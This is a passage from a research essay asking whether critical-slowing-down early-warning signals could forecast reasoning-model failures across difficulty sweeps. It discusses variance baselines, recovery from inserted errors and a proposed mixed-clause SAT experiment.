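A measurement can also miss a warning that exists. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that fluctuations in the stable part of a system can hide those in the part losing stability until just before the tipping point. Suppose 90% of a signal's variance at the start comes from the stable part. Three quarters of the way to the tipping point, the variance from the other part has doubled, but the total variance has risen by only 10%. Average token entropy could have this problem, because much of it comes from harmless choices of wording.

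Tests on real systems have given mixed results. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, analysed 105 seizures recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 people. At about one in seven of the 1,647 recording sites, variance or autocorrelation in the four hours before a seizure differed from its value at other times by more than chance would explain. At most of these sites, the measures were lower before a seizure rather than higher.

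*Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (Maturana, Meisel and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion from 2,871 seizures in 14 patients, some followed for more than a year. Variance and autocorrelation rose and fell in cycles lasting from hours to weeks, and in most patients seizures tended to occur while these measures were rising. This could help forecast seizures, but it is weaker evidence of a tipping point, because daily rhythms such as sleep affect the measures and may also affect the risk of a seizure. Wilkat and colleagues found that such rhythms accounted for much of the variation in their recordings.

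In a more recent test, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five honey bee hives infested with mites, four of which collapsed, with five treated hives that all survived. With temperatures recorded every 20 minutes, the trend in variance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.53, and the trend in autocorrelation with 0.38. The fall in average temperature did best, at 0.66, though with ten hives the standard error is nearly 0.2. In simulations, the signs that the theory predicts took about 1,600 days of data to become significant, which is much longer than a beekeeper can wait.

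### A sweep is not one system

The theory's most basic condition is that the measurements follow one system through time, and a difficulty sweep does not meet it. The model attempts each puzzle in a fresh session, so nothing carries over from the five-disk puzzle to the six-disk one. Researchers could run the levels in random order and get the same results, whereas shuffling the years of a climate record would destroy its autocorrelation. Running the whole sweep in one conversation would give the model a memory of earlier puzzles, but having them in the prompt could also change how it solves the next one.

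A single long attempt is closer to what the theory describes, since it is one process that unfolds over time, but it may not deteriorate gradually either. De Negri and colleagues found that, on the model for which most alarms came late, classifiers flagged about the same share of tokens just before a loop as earlier in the response.

The physics of phase transitions is a better match for a sweep, because physicists can measure a material separately at each temperature. Hagstrom and Levin (2021) explain in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* that whether there is a warning depends on the kind of transition. Fluctuations grow before a continuous transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it warms. Before a discontinuous one, such as water freezing, they stay limited and nothing unusual happens.

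The exception is a material that stays in its old state past the transition, because its fluctuations can grow as that state becomes unstable. A model that starts every problem afresh has no old state to stay in. An abrupt collapse in accuracy is therefore no reason to expect a warning, and the comparison with freezing water suggests, if anything, that there is none.

### Why the variance of right and wrong answers rises anyway

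Someone looking for critical slowing down in a sweep over difficulty levels will almost certainly find rising variance. If right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the outcomes of a model with accuracy p have variance p(1 − p). This is 0.02 at 98% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%, and it falls again below 50%. The same peak appears whether accuracy collapses within one level or declines evenly over twenty, so it is not evidence of a critical transition.

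Autocorrelation can also rise for the trivial reason that the answers come from levels with different accuracy. Suppose a researcher lists 200 answers in order of difficulty, half from a level with 90% accuracy and half from a level with 50%. Neighbouring outcomes then have a correlation of about 0.19, even if every answer is independent, because neighbours nearly always come from the same level.

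Separating the sources of variance is more informative. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total into prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data variance, which comes from differences between questions. A model with 50% accuracy might solve every problem half of the time, or always solve the same half of the problems. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases, but it is all prediction variance in the first and all data variance in the second. With two attempts per problem, the prediction variance is half the share of problems with one right and one wrong answer.

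However, prediction variance, like disagreement between answers, cannot rise while every answer is right. To find a change at that stage, researchers need to measure something that can vary between correct answers, such as the length of the reasoning in repeated attempts at one problem.

Such a quantity needs a baseline too. Going from five disks to seven multiplies the number of moves by about 4. If the amount of text per move varies independently from move to move, the variance of the total length also grows about 4-fold. If some attempts are wordier than others throughout, it can grow about 17-fold. Only a larger rise would need another explanation.

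### Recovery from an inserted error

Researchers can also measure recovery directly by disturbing the model and observing how it responds. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a simple method. The experimenter writes an unhelpful thought at the start of the model's reasoning, lets the model continue, and compares its accuracy with and without the insertion.

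This works on problems the model always solves, which is where a warning would have to appear. The method in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does not, because it starts from a model's own wrong answer, and there may be none on the easy levels of a sweep. It cuts the wrong answer at points from 10% to 90% of its length and generates 32 continuations from each point.

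Some evidence suggests that models recover less well on harder tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered a step in models' reasoning and checked whether the error carried through. It carried through in 3.9% of cases on the dataset with the highest accuracy (86.5%) and in 40.9% on the one with the lowest (57.9%). The easiest dataset was also the only one where numbers were altered, so this gap may partly reflect the type of error. Each type of alteration used on the other two datasets carried through 12 to 24 percentage points more often on the harder one.

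Differences in accuracy alone can produce such a pattern, because a model that discards an inserted error still has to solve the problem, and it solves hard problems less often. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen3-1.7B recovered from inserted distractions in 41% of cases on problems it normally solved once in eight attempts, and in 91% on problems it solved every time. A sweep should therefore compare recovery only on problems that the model always solves when undisturbed. Recovery could still show a signal on such problems, since the larger QwQ-32B recovered on only 69% of them.

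In the Tower of Hanoi, an experimenter could measure something close to the theory's recovery rate, k, by inserting a legal but wrong move into the reasoning and counting the moves until the model is back on the shortest route. Suppose half of the attempts are still off the route after 4 moves with five disks, and after 8 moves with seven disks. If recovery is exponential, k has halved, from 0.17 to 0.09 per move. If accuracy without the insertion were still perfect at seven disks, the slower recovery would be a promising warning sign.

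### A sweep with mixed clauses

Random satisfiability problems can have either kind of transition, so they allow a sharper test. In *2+p-SAT* (1999), Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues studied formulas that mix clauses of two and three literals. When fewer than about 41% of the clauses have three literals, the satisfiability threshold is where there is one two-literal clause per variable, as in 2-SAT. With 20% three-literal clauses, the total density at the threshold is 1/0.8 = 1.25 clauses per variable.

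The two kinds of transition differ in how variables freeze. Here, a variable is frozen if it has the same value in every assignment that breaks as few clauses as possible. When fewer than 41% of the clauses have three variables, the number of frozen variables grows gradually from zero as the density passes the threshold. Above 41%, a large share of all variables freezes at once, about half in pure 3-SAT.

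The share also affects how hard the formulas are to solve. At the threshold, a DPLL-type solver's median effort grew in proportion to the number of variables when the share was 0%, 20% or 40%, but exponentially when it was 60%. Monasson and colleagues suggest that sudden freezing explains the exponential growth, because a solver that gives a frozen variable the wrong value early on takes a long time to undo the mistake.

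A language-model experiment could use three density sweeps, with sizes chosen so that the formulas are about equally long at the threshold. The thresholds in the table are for very large formulas, so the experiment would need a solver to find the thresholds for the sizes used.

| Share of three-literal clauses | Variables | Clauses at the threshold | Literals in the formula | Frozen variables appear |
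|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 175 | 385 | gradually |
| 60% | 60 | at most 150 | at most 390 | suddenly |
| 100% | 30 | 128 | 384 | suddenly |

Each sweep would run from well below its threshold to well above it, with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at every level. If the model already failed far below the thresholds in a pilot, all three sizes would have to be smaller.

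The next table shows how the model's uncertainty should change under four hypotheses about what it follows.

| Uncertainty follows | 20% three-literal clauses | 100% three-literal clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the formula | keeps rising past the threshold | keeps rising past the threshold |
| Search effort | changes little | rises to the threshold, then falls |
| Frozen variables | rises slowly from the threshold on | jumps at the threshold |
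| Chains of forced values | rises before the threshold | shows no such rise |

Only the chains would give the kind of warning that physicists associate with continuous transitions. If the ratio of two-literal clauses to variables is a, setting one variable fixes 1/(1 − a) values on average, including its own. This average rises from 2 at a = 0.5 to 10 at a = 0.9, so the chains get much longer before the threshold. Pure 3-SAT has no two-literal clauses to start such chains. The 60% formulas have both two-literal clauses and sudden freezing, so their results would help show which of these matters.

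In formulas this small, the contrast will be less clear. Monasson and colleagues found that small formulas have some frozen variables even below the threshold, so freezing that is sudden in theory may look gradual in practice. The solver should therefore count the frozen variables in each formula. The discontinuous transition above 41% also shares some features with continuous transitions, so a rise in uncertainty before it would not refute the theory.

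The model's accuracy may follow neither pattern. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that models can fail on long formulas that need hardly any search. Accuracy could therefore collapse far below the threshold, and a change in uncertainty near the threshold would come too late to warn of the collapse. If accuracy collapsed at about the same formula length in all three sweeps, regardless of their thresholds, the physics of satisfiability would be of little use for predicting when the model fails.
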